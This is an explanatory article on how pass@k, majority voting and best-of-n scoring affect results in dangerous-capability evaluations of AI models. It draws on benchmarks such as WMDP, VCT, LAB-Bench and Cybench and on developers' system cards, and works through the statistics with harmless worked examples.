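# Majority voting and pass@k scoring in dangerous-capability evaluations

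## What do dangerous-capability evaluations measure, and why does the number of attempts matter?

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm, most often with biological or chemical weapons or through cyberattacks. AI developers run these tests on their new models, as do government AI institutes. The results usually appear in the model report or system card that accompanies a model's release. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for writing these reports, describes the tests as a key part of AI companies' safety policies, their voluntary commitments to the White House, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

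### What the tests are for

The tests help developers decide what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for handling severe risks, sets two levels of capability. A model at the High level would significantly increase an existing risk, and OpenAI may deploy it only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce that risk. A model at the Critical level would open a new route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while it is still developing the model.

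Nobody can directly observe whether a model has crossed one of these lines, so OpenAI uses automated tests as proxies. It sets an indicative threshold for each test in advance, a score at which the model may have crossed the line. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results. It can either conclude whether the model has crossed the line or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or probing by human experts.

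OpenAI followed this procedure in September 2026 with a model called GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places the model at Critical in cybersecurity and at High in biology and chemistry. The model scored above the indicative thresholds on three of OpenAI's four tests of laboratory troubleshooting, but on one of those three it did so only because OpenAI counted refusals as successes. Safety training makes a model decline some questions that it may be able to answer.

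### Items and benchmarks

An evaluation consists of items, each a single question or task. The simplest item is a multiple-choice question with one right option. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published several thousand four-choice questions in *The WMDP Benchmark* as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They left out the most sensitive information and asked about its precursors, its components and closely related information. They argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. A high score is weaker evidence that the model could help, since it may still be unable to combine the pieces in the right order.

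OpenAI's own test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting has the same format. OpenAI wrote the test's 60 unpublished four-choice questions with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents. The tacit-knowledge questions cover what people outside the field would struggle to find out, and the troubleshooting questions cover what only someone who has tried the procedure would know.

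Select-all-that-apply items are harder to get right by luck. The best-known collection is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organization SecureBio. Each item describes a practical problem in a virology laboratory, often with an image, and the model must work out what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that the test had 322 questions after the organization removed those that non-experts could answer with a web search. In the select-all format, the model must pick out the true statements from a list of four to ten. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model whose weights anyone can download, gives the usual scoring rule, under which a response earns credit only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect one. Four statements allow 16 selections and ten allow 1,024, so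 a blind guess rarely succeeds on the longer items.

VCT also illustrates how loosely a test of this kind relates to harm. It measures whether a model can give the kind of advice that people normally need years of training to offer. All the techniques in it are standard methods that researchers use every day, and SecureBio says explicitly that the test does not measure hazard as such.

Open-ended items have no answer options. To build the ProtocolQA benchmark, the research organization FutureHouse took published laboratory protocols, changed or left out a step, described the failed result, and asked how to fix the procedure. The original items are multiple choice, and the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model, covers 82 of them in that form. OpenAI rewrote 108 as short-answer questions, reasoning that this makes the test harder and more realistic. ProtocolQA is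 part of LAB-Bench, FutureHouse's larger suite of biology-research tasks. The 2026 revision of LAB-Bench includes free-response tasks, according to *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from scientists' requests to AI agents.

Graders of free-response answers generally work from a rubric, a list of the points that a good answer must contain. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company wrote detailed rubrics with Gryphon Scientific for a set of long-form questions on biological threats, then had another model apply them after checking that model's judgments against those of a biosecurity expert. Reflection AI uses a jury of three models for one of its biology tests and accepts an answer when most of the jury does. This vote among graders on a single answer differs from majority voting as a way of scoring a model, in which the votes are many answers given by the model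 being tested.

Most cyber evaluations use tasks in which success can be checked automatically. In a capture-the-flag task, the model can run commands in a computer environment and must exploit a vulnerable system to recover a hidden string, the flag. A short program compares the submitted string with the real one, so nobody has to judge the quality of the work. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 such tasks from four professional-level competitions. The first human team to solve the easiest task took two minutes, and the first to solve the hardest took 24 hours and 54 minutes. Because the outcome of a task is all or nothing, *Cybench* also divides each task into subtasks, which allow partial credit.

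A cyber range is a larger exercise of the same sort, set in a simulated network. OpenAI built one that imitates the systems of a small online retailer. The model starts on one machine and has to exploit several weaknesses in sequence to reach sensitive data in another part of the network.

### Why one model gives several answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. An early draw can change the reasoning in the rest of the answer. In a capture-the-flag task, it can lead to a different first command and then to a quite different understanding of the target. Evaluators can reduce the randomness, but they may then be testing the model under conditions in which people do not use it. Reflection AI kept each model's recommended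 sampling settings, ran every automated biology benchmark three times and pooled the results.

A model's answers to the same question can vary widely between attempts. OpenAI reports that when SecureBio tested ChatGPT agent in 2025, it wanted questions that an earlier model, o3, could not reliably answer, so it defined a hard question as one that o3 got right in at most three of ten runs. If o3 got a question right three times in ten, neither "o3 can answer this" nor "o3 cannot answer this" describes its performance well. Whether o3 gets credit for the question depends on how many attempts the evaluator makes and how it scores them.

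### Four ways to score the same attempts

An attempt, which developers also call a "sample" or "rollout", is one independent run of a model on one item. For example, a harmless item might be "What is the sum of the first ten prime numbers?", for which the correct answer is 129. It is easy to count 1 as a prime by mistake, which gives 101. A model might make five attempts at this item and answer 129, 101, 101, 129 and 101.

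Pass@1 is the success rate someone can expect from a single attempt. If two of five attempts are right, the estimate is 40%. A hundred attempts would give a more precise estimate of the same quantity.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Under pass@5, an item counts as solved if any of the five attempts is right. Because k is part of the definition, increasing it raises the score of any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, in addition to steadying the estimate.

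Under a majority vote, the evaluator takes the most common of the k answers and grades only that one. The papers and system cards also call this consensus@k, cons@k or self-consistency. In the example, 101 wins by three votes to two, so the model gets no credit. If one of the three attempts that gave 101 had given 129 instead, the model would have earned full credit. Despite the name, the winning answer doesn't need a majority, only more votes than any other answer. Two votes out of five would be enough if the other three attempts all gave different answers. Voting also requires answers that can match, which is easy with lettered options but difficult with paragraphs of laboratory advice, because no two will be identical.

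Best-of-n scores only the attempt that a checker or grader ranks highest. A checker is anything that can tell a successful attempt from a failed one. In the prime number example, someone who tests whether each number is prime and redoes the addition would pick 129. With a perfect checker, best-of-5 succeeds whenever pass@5 does. A grader who goes by how confident the explanation sounds might well choose 101, and best-of-5 would then fail even though some of the attempts were correct.

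Developers have used more than one of these scores. In 2024 OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 69% consensus@10 on a tacit-knowledge and troubleshooting set, meaning that the most common of ten answers was right for 69% of the items. A year later, OpenAI used pass@12 for the capture-the-flag tasks in its ChatGPT agent evaluation. Readers cannot infer these choices from a percentage alone, so McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state the item format, the number of runs, and whether a figure is, for example, a mean or a maximum.

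### Two ways to be wrong

A score can be too low because the test missed a capability that a determined person could draw out, or too high because it counts successes that no user could use. OpenAI wants tests with "high precision and high recall", which addresses both errors. High recall means that the tests flag most of the models above the capability threshold, and high precision means that most of the flagged models are above it.

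If the test misses a real capability, a developer may release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs. McCaslin and colleagues point out that releasing an open-weight model is often irreversible, because anyone can download and keep it. If the test finds a capability the model lacks, the resulting restrictions protect nobody. Much of the burden falls on legitimate researchers, because so much of the knowledge in these tests is ordinary science. Missing a real capability seems worse to me on most accounts of catastrophic risk, but if a developer routinely made the second mistake, its thresholds would soon be uninformative.

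The number of attempts affects both mistakes. A model that solves a certain kind of hacking task in one attempt out of ten has a pass@1 of 10%, which looks weak. But an attacker who can run it 20 times and needs only one success would get there about 88% of the time, if the attempts are independent. A single-attempt score would understate the capability available to that attacker.

A model with no relevant knowledge that guesses at four-choice questions will pick the right option at least once in five attempts on about 76% of them. Although a pass@5 of 76% would be alarming on a test of dangerous knowledge, here it would mean nothing, because a person looking at the guesses could not tell which were right. How much guessing inflates the score depends on the question format. On a select-all question, five blind guesses include the right selection about 28% of the time with four statements,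 and less than 0.5% of the time with ten.

OpenAI says its evaluations should approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract, and it treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what may emerge later. That is a reason to score generously, since people who misuse models can also try again. But generous scoring can overstate what an adversary could extract, because a right answer among wrong ones is useful only to someone who can identify it, and that ability depends on the task and the person.

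The five attempts at the prime-number item score 40% under pass@1, full credit under pass@5, and zero under a majority vote. Under best-of-5, they get either full credit or zero, depending on who picks the answer. On a laboratory or hacking test with results close to an indicative threshold, the choice of scoring method could determine whether a developer adds safeguards.

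## How are pass@k, majority vote and best-of-n calculated?

An evaluator calculates pass@1 or pass@k from the number of attempts, n, and the number of successes, c, on each item. A majority vote also depends on whether the wrong answers match, and best-of-n depends on who or what picks the attempt to grade.

### Estimating pass@k

The simplest way to measure pass@5 is to make five attempts at each item and count the items with at least one success. Kulal and colleagues scored computer-generated programs this way in 2019. The drawback is noise: every item comes out as either 0 or 1, and another five attempts might reverse it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, published the estimator that is now standard. Their paper introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. They made 200 attempts at each programming problem and calculated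 pass@k for values of k up to 100 with this formula:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of possible groups of k attempts from the n attempts, and C(n−c, k) is the number of those groups that contain only failures, since n−c attempts failed. Dividing C(n−c, k) by C(n, k) gives the share of groups without a success, and subtracting that from 1 gives the share with at least one. If there are fewer than k failures, every group contains a success, and the formula gives 1. The evaluator applies the formula to each item and averages the results.

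Suppose a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts. Seven of the ten attempts failed, so pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For pass@3, 35 of the 120 possible groups of three attempts contain only failures, so the result is 1 − 35/120 ≈ 0.71. For pass@5, 21 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only failures, so the result is 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.92.

With 1 success in 16 attempts, pass@1 is 0.06. Pass@12 is 0.75, because 455 of the 1,820 possible groups of 12 attempts leave out the one success. Changing the result of a single attempt would move pass@12 to 0 (no successes) or 0.95 (two successes). An estimate this sensitive needs an error margin, particularly near a risk threshold.

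Chen and colleagues show that calculating pass@k as 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, where c/n is the observed success rate, gives a biased estimate. The result is too low on average because the curve flattens as the success rate rises, so an overestimate of the rate raises the result less than an equal underestimate lowers it. In the two examples, this formula gives 0.83 where the estimator gives 0.92, and 0.54 where it gives 0.75. The formula is exact only when the true success rate, p, is known and replaces c/n. The hypothetical cases below assume a known p, so they use 1 − (1 − p)^k.

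Pass@k has to be calculated for each item and then averaged, because it can't be worked out from an average pass@1. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Model A has a 50% chance of success on every item, while model B always succeeds on half the items and never on the others. Both have an average pass@1 of 50%, but pass@10 is 99.9% for A and still 50% for B.

Scores also depend on temperature, the sampling setting that controls how randomly each token is drawn. For one small Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 the best pass@100. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps when only one has to succeed. Two reports that use the same k may therefore have different scores because of temperature alone.

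### What a majority vote converges to

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced majority voting over a model's written-out reasoning. If the k attempts end in the answers a₁, a₂, …, aₖ, the vote selects

argmax over a of Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

The term 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 when attempt i gave the answer a, and 0 otherwise. The sum is the number of votes for a, and argmax returns the answer with the most votes.

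Wang and colleagues expected voting to help because different valid ways of reasoning through a problem lead to the same correct answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, voting over 40 attempts raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. The baseline used one answer per problem, generated by always choosing the most probable next token, which is slightly different from averaging over random attempts.

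Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) proved in *Inference Scaling Laws* that, as the number of attempts grows, the majority-vote score tends to the share of items on which the model's most probable final answer (its modal answer) is correct. Each item's score tends to 1 if the modal answer is correct and to 0 if it is wrong, even if that answer is only slightly more probable than the next.

The result of a majority vote depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. For example, a model might pick the correct option 40% of the time on each of two four-option items. On the "scattered" item, the wrong options draw 25%, 20% and 15% of the attempts. On the "concentrated" item, one wrong option draws 50%, and the other two share the remaining 10%.

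| Item | Correct option | Most popular wrong option | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Vote with many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 40% | 25% | 0.40 | 0.994 | tends to 1 |
| Concentrated | 40% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.994 | tends to 0 |

Pass@1 and pass@10 are the same for both items because neither depends on which wrong answers the model gave. Voting over three attempts also barely separates the items. If the evaluator breaks ties at random, the vote is right about 45% of the time on the scattered item and 39% on the concentrated one. With 100 attempts, a normal approximation gives roughly 97% and 14%. The concentrated item is still some way above its limit of 0% because the correct answer's 40% share is close enough to the leading wrong answer's 50% that the correct answer can still win by chance.

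Dragoi and colleagues distinguish cons@k from maj@k, a stricter score that requires more than half the attempts to be correct. With many attempts, the scattered item passes under cons@k but fails under maj@k because the model is right only 40% of the time. Researchers do not use the two labels consistently.

### Why voting levels off and pass@k keeps rising

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Minerva, a family of Google models trained for mathematics and science, and described the difference between majority vote and pass@k. On MATH, a set of school competition problems, a single answer from the 62-billion-parameter version was right on 27.6% of the problems. A majority vote over 256 attempts was right on 43.4%, and at least one of 256 attempts was right on 84.5%.

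Most of the gain from voting came early. Voting reached 97% of its large-k accuracy after 64 attempts on MATH and after only 16 on the easier GSM8K. Lewkowycz and colleagues explain that extra votes only make the evaluator surer of which answer is the most common. Once that is clear, more votes don't improve accuracy. Pass@k also counts correct answers that a model produces only rarely, and more attempts keep finding them. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, pass@256 is 0.92 for that problem, while a majority vote would almost certainly fail.

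Some of the successes in the tail were false, because the program that graded Minerva compared only final answers, not the reasoning. The researchers read the solutions to problems on which the vote had failed and a single attempt had succeeded, and estimated that about 30% of these solutions had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. Among ordinary single answers marked correct, the figure was 8%. After removing the false successes, they estimated that pass@256 was above 68%. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) covers several methods of using extra attempts and finds that accuracy rises with more attempts under both automatic and manual grading, but the gap between the two does not close.

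### Guessing on multiple-choice items

A model that guesses at random among four options has a pass@1 of 0.25 and a pass@10 of 1 − 0.75^10 = 0.94. Its majority-vote score is 0.25 however many attempts it makes, because each option is equally likely to win the vote.

Pass@10 also does not distinguish well between ignorance and partial knowledge. Suppose another model takes a test of hazardous knowledge, knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest. Its pass@1 is 0.55, more than twice the blind guesser's, but its pass@10 is 0.97, only slightly above the guesser's 0.94.

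*INFUSER* (2026), a paper on a method for training reasoning models, leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparisons for this reason. A small k does not solve the problem, because blind guessing among four options already scores 0.44 at k = 2. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values of k between 2 and 32, on the grounds that a very large k rewards flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer by chance. That range may suit open-ended mathematics, but it gives little protection against guessing on a four-option test.

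Numerical answers have the same problem when only a few values are plausible. Dragoi and colleagues used a set of probability problems whose correct answers take only 30 different values. A model without special training in reasoning reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 attempts. Any model with some chance of success on every item will reach 100% given enough attempts.

They propose a different score, Cover@τ (tau), the share of items on which the proportion of successful attempts is at least τ. At τ = 0.5, with enough attempts to measure each success rate well, the blind guesser scores 0 and the model with partial knowledge scores 40%, the share of items it knows. On a broader group of mathematics tasks unlike those used in training, the same untrained model succeeded in at least 20% of its attempts on 14.9% of the problems, and in at least 80% on only 1.1%.

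Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weights of k(1 − τ)^(k−1). As k grows, the weight moves towards the lowest thresholds. At k = 10, 94% of the weight lies below a threshold of 25%, the success rate of someone guessing among four options. The guesser's pass@10 is the same 0.94. Cover@τ is calculated from the success rate on each item, so an evaluator who already has enough attempts for a good pass@k estimate could also report Cover@τ without running more.

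### Select-all items: one vote or several

On a select-all item, an evaluator can either treat each complete selection as one answer and pick the most common one, or take a separate vote on each statement and combine the results into one selection.

Suppose a model makes five attempts at an item that asks it to select from five statements, and each attempt is wrong about only one statement, a different one each time. All five selections are wrong, so pass@5 is 0 and no vote on complete selections can succeed. But four of the five attempts are right about each statement, so voting on each statement separately produces the correct selection. Voting this way can therefore score higher than pass@k, which is the upper limit for votes on complete answers. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) applies the same idea to proofreading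 by keeping only the individual corrections that recur across a model's attempts.

Voting on each statement separately can improve accuracy a lot. Suppose a model judges each of five statements correctly 85% of the time, and its judgments are independent. A single attempt then gets all five right 0.85^5 = 44% of the time. With 11 attempts, the vote on one statement is correct whenever at least six attempts are, which happens 99.7% of the time, so all five votes are correct about 99% of the time. Voting on complete selections improves accuracy more slowly, reaching about 90% after 11 attempts.

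The argument for separate votes is Condorcet's jury theorem. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that if an odd number of independent judges are each right more than half the time, the majority is more likely to be right with every pair of judges added, and that probability tends to 1.

A model's attempts meet these conditions only on some statements. For example, a model may average 85% by always judging four of the five statements correctly and getting the fifth right only 25% of the time. It then gives the full correct selection in 25% of attempts. An 11-way vote on each statement lowers that figure to about 3%, because the majority is nearly always wrong on the fifth. The attempts are still independent draws, but they share the misconception because they come from the same model, and repeating the question does not remove it.

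### How often wrong answers agree

How much voting can help depends on whether real models' errors are more like those on the scattered item or the concentrated one. According to *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026), high agreement on a wrong answer is possible only if one wrong answer attracts most of the votes. If the errors spread evenly over three alternatives, none of them can draw more than a third of the attempts, so any answer above a third must be correct. But the paper's median results imply that, on items where the most common answer was wrong, the leading wrong answer took between two-thirds and three-quarters of all the wrong attempts, compared with five-sixths on the concentrated item above and about two-fifths on the scattered one.

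The step-by-step reasoning of newer models may make this worse. For *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) collected 74,944 attempts on five benchmarks from the same models with reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to a question were more likely to match with reasoning on. This hurt voting less than it might have, because reasoning also left fewer problems on which a vote could change the outcome. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers that the model seemed confident in, but none of 280 combinations of method, benchmark and model beat a plain vote after correction for the number of comparisons. Wu and colleagues did find weighted votes consistently better, but their weights came from a separate model trained to score solutions.

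Voting can do worse than a single attempt. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports a score of 78.5 for one call to Google's Gemini on questions about what a video implies, and 77.4 for a vote over three runs. The same misreading often appeared in at least two of the three runs. The difference is small and three runs are few, but the result is consistent with the arithmetic of voting.

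Adding other models to a vote does not necessarily make it more accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a multiple-choice benchmark, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) suggests that mixed panels can help if the models make different mistakes. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, though, the developer wants to know what one model can do, which a mixed panel would not measure.

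In the extreme case, the model gives the same wrong answer every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls this a self-consistent error and tests for it with 15 randomly sampled answers plus one generated without randomness. If all 16 are the same wrong answer, the model scores zero on both pass@16 and majority vote.

### Best-of-n and imperfect checkers

With a perfect checker, best-of-n equals pass@n. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k this way, as the best of k attempts picked by an oracle. If the checker picks at random, best-of-n is no better than pass@1.

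Most checkers fall in between. A version of Codex with further training solved 37.7% of the programming problems in one attempt. Given 100 attempts and a checker that ran the benchmark's own tests, it solved 77.5%. When the researchers instead chose the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%, so this method often missed a correct program that was among the attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found a similar gap on a larger scale. Three methods of selecting an answer, including a reward model (a model trained to score answers), stopped improving at around 100 attempts, while the share of problems with at least one correct attempt kept rising to above 95%.

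More attempts can also lower a best-of-n score. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a checker to estimate whether a solution was correct and submitted the solution it ranked highest. Their smaller model's results improved up to 400 attempts per problem and then declined. A larger pool contains more correct solutions, but it is also more likely to include a wrong one that the checker ranks above them.

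A checker that only accepts or rejects has a similar limit. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p, and the checker accepts every correct attempt but also lets through a wrong one with probability e. Someone who keeps trying until the checker accepts an attempt will end up with a correct one with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)e)

This formula does not depend on the number of attempts. If p and e are both 5%, the accepted attempt is correct 51% of the time, while pass@100 for the same item is 99.4%.

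Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this limit on programming problems. They used the problems' original tests as the checker, then graded the accepted programs with a much more thorough set. Weaker models were more likely to produce wrong programs that passed the original tests, and some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. Using the original tests for both selection and grading would have hidden this, because every selected program would have counted as a success.

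They then gave each accepted wrong program a penalty. In many cases the best number of attempts was five or fewer, and when the penalty was high enough, it was sometimes zero. A small calculation shows why the best number can be so low. Take an easy problem with p = 50% and a hard one with p = 1%, and let the checker accept 5% of wrong attempts. An accepted answer is right 95% of the time on the easy problem but only 17% of the time on the hard one. If a correct answer earns one point, an accepted wrong answer loses one, and no accepted answer scores zero, the expected total for both problems peaks at 0.71 after four attempts. With up to 100 attempts, it drops to 0.24, because the easy problem usually has an accepted answer within the first few attempts and the later ones mostly produce accepted wrong answers to the hard problem.

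*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern for checkers used in training. When human experts re-examined accepted solutions, errors were more common among those that had taken more attempts to find. AI judges underestimated the number of errors.

### Combining votes and a checker

*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) combines voting, which ignores an answer's quality, with best-of-n, which ignores how often the model gave the answer. The model produces N answers. The method discards every answer whose share of the attempts falls below a set threshold, and a reward model picks the k highest-scoring answers from those left. The problem counts as solved if any of the k is correct. The paper calls the result Pass@k, but the k answers are selected from a much larger number of attempts, so its "Pass@10" is not comparable with the score from Chen and colleagues' estimator.

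Their proofs concern the worst case. If several wrong answers are each more common than the correct one, voting still fails with more attempts, even when a perfect reward model weights the votes. For best-of-N, the shortfall is at least an amount that grows with √(Nε²/k) up to a fixed limit, where ε² is the average squared error in the reward model's scores. Best-of-Majority replaces N with 1/p, where p is the model's chance of giving the correct answer. Once there are enough attempts to measure how common each answer is, making more does no harm. However, the threshold used in the proof depends on p, which a user would not normally know. If the threshold is too high, the method discards correct answers that the model gives only rarely.

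The experiments used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and a reward model trained on mathematics. The table gives the percentage of the 500 problems in MATH-500 that were solved, with 500 attempts at each.

| Method | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 83.6 | 88.8 | 90.0 |
| Majority vote | 86.4 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| Best-of-Majority, 0.5% threshold | 86.8 | 89.6 | 90.2 |
| Best-of-Majority, 1.5% threshold | 87.4 | 89.4 | 89.8 |

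With one submission, the higher threshold beat a plain vote by one percentage point, or five problems, and beat best-of-N by 19 problems. The advantage over best-of-N came from ignoring the reward model's scores for answers that appeared fewer than eight times in 500 attempts. With ten submissions, the methods were within two problems of one another. On harder problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, Di and colleagues varied N from 100 to 2,000. Best-of-N tended to get worse as N grew, and majority voting scored low throughout. From N = 200 upwards, Best-of-Majority did better than both and declined little as N rose.

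## How much does majority voting raise accuracy on biology and chemistry questions?

The clearest gains from majority voting are in mathematics, where a wrong answer can be almost any number. Most biology and chemistry tests are multiple choice, with wrong options meant to be plausible, so wrong answers are more likely to match and voting corrects fewer of them. Few researchers have measured the effect on the tests that developers use, so most of the evidence comes from general science questions.

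### Results on developers' own tests

OpenAI made the most direct comparison. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, on the company's multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. They tried majority voting to see whether more computation per question would raise the score. Adding votes did not help, and they concluded that voting was not an effective way to draw out more ability on this test.

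In July 2025 OpenAI reported that every model it had tried on this set scored between 63% and 80%, and that the strongest version of gpt-oss was within a point of o3. The model therefore probably missed at least a fifth of the questions without voting, which left room for voting to raise its score. The test has only 60 questions, each worth 1.7 points, so a gain of ten points would be noticeable but a gain of one or two would be easy to miss.

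The text of the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives no single-attempt score to compare with GPT-4o's 69% under consensus@10. On a four-option question, an answer needs at least four of ten votes to win outright, and it can lose with four if another option gets five. If the correct answer won with four votes on 69% of the questions and got no votes on the rest, the average single-attempt score would be 28%. If it won unanimously on 69% and lost five to four on the rest, the average would be 81%. Neither extreme is likely, but readers can't tell from the text whether voting added ten points or none.

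*Which Answers Agree?* (2026) covers the general case. Evaluators who record how often the model gave each answer can calculate the expected result of a vote over any smaller number of attempts, without running the model again. Recording only which attempts were right is enough to calculate pass@k, but not the result of a vote.

We found no comparison of single-attempt accuracy with majority-vote accuracy on WMDP, VCT or ProtocolQA, although one would be easy to make on WMDP because its questions are multiple choice.

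### Large gains for agents on LAB-Bench

Voting helped much more on two parts of LAB-Bench, SeqQA and LitQA2. FutureHouse measured the effect in *Aviary* (2024), a paper on training AI agents, which are models that can use tools and work through a task in several steps. SeqQA has textbook-style questions about DNA and protein sequences. LitQA2 asks about findings in research papers, which the agent has to search for and read. Both are multiple choice.

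Voting over 32 runs raised the agents' accuracy by about 20 percentage points on both sets. A model that answered the SeqQA questions without tools gained about 10 points, from a much lower starting score. Most of the improvement came from the first four runs. FutureHouse also ran a small, cheap agent 945 times on each SeqQA question, and voting accuracy rose from 86% with 32 runs to 89% with all 945.

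That small agent was a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which FutureHouse had trained on questions of the same type. The highest earlier score on SeqQA was 87%, which the US and UK AI Safety Institutes measured when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Majority voting brought the small agent level with that much larger model, one of the leading models of 2024, though the comparison is loose because the tools and questions differed.

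Some of the 20-point gain may have come from discarding failed runs. FutureHouse removed runs in which the agent said it was unsure or stopped without answering, and counted votes only among the rest. Suppose an agent answers correctly in 60% of its runs, incorrectly in 20%, and not at all in the other 20%. Its single-run accuracy is 60% if a missing answer counts as wrong, but 75% among the runs that produced an answer. Repeating each failed run until it produced an answer would add those 15 points without any voting.

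FutureHouse suggests that agents benefit more because their runs vary more than plain answers do. This seems plausible to me. An agent may run out of steps or make a bad tool call in one run and avoid the problem in the next. Unlike a mistaken belief about chemistry, such accidents give no particular reason to expect the same wrong option each time.

### Graduate-level science questions

The fullest study of voting on science questions, *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026), uses GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. GPQA Diamond is a general science test, but its format and difficulty resemble those of the knowledge tests that developers use. Bahuguna collected 64 attempts at every question from each of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Both models write out some reasoning before they answer, but neither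 has the training in long reasoning that newer models have.

Majority voting raised average accuracy slightly. Qwen's accuracy rose from 34.2% for a single attempt to 36.9% for a majority vote over 64 attempts, and Llama's rose from 27.3% to 31.3%. But voting lowered Qwen's accuracy on 56.6% of the questions and Llama's on 65.7%.

Majority voting can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions, because the gains are larger than the losses. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time on each of two questions where its most common answer is wrong, and 35% of the time on a third where its most common answer is correct. With enough votes, its accuracy falls to 0% on the first two and rises to 100% on the third, so its average accuracy rises from 32% to 33%. In Bahuguna's data, the largest loss on any question was 47 points, and the largest gain was 70.

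The share of harmed questions makes voting look more harmful than it is. A question counts as harmed if the vote gets it wrong and at least one of the 64 attempts was right. A weak model's vote will be wrong on most questions in a hard test, so most of them will count as harmed almost automatically. Qwen's vote was wrong on about 63% of the questions, and 57% counted as harmed. For Llama, the figures were about 69% and 66%. A model whose vote was right on 90% of the questions could show this kind of harm on at most about 10% of them.

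The average gain matters more for a test score, and Qwen's depended heavily on which questions were used. Bahuguna used 47 questions to form hypotheses and kept the other 151 to test predictions registered in advance. Voting raised Qwen's score by about 11 points on the 47 questions, which were easier, but not on the 151, where it scored 31.8% with and without voting. Llama did gain on the 151, from 25.2% to 30.5%. Error margins often don't account for this kind of variation between questions. OpenAI, for example, calculates its margins for pass@1 by resampling attempts at the same questions, and warns that they can be too narrow for small tests.

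Voting did the most damage in chemistry. The table gives the share of questions on which it lowered accuracy.

| Subject | Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 19 | 36.8% | 42.1% |
| Chemistry | 93 | 66.7% | 68.8% |
| Physics | 86 | 50.0% | 67.4% |
| All | 198 | 56.6% | 65.7% |

The biology figures represent seven questions for Qwen and eight for Llama. With only 19 questions in total, the margin of error is about 20 points either way, so the study can't establish that voting is safer in biology. Bahuguna also says the numbers are too small to explain why the subjects differ.

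Llama is a poor test of voting in any subject, because its single-attempt accuracy was barely above the 25% that random guessing would give. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed votes by stronger models on the same benchmark. The data came from 53 people on a graduate course, who each wrote their own prompts for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models and collected 50 answers at a time. The gains in the last four rows below follow from the paper's figures for single-attempt accuracy and the number of votes that went wrong.

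| Model | Single attempt | Majority vote | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 27.3% | 31.3% | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2% | 36.9% | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 38.5% | 40.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.4% | 48.0% | 0.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.2% | 51.6% | 2.4 |
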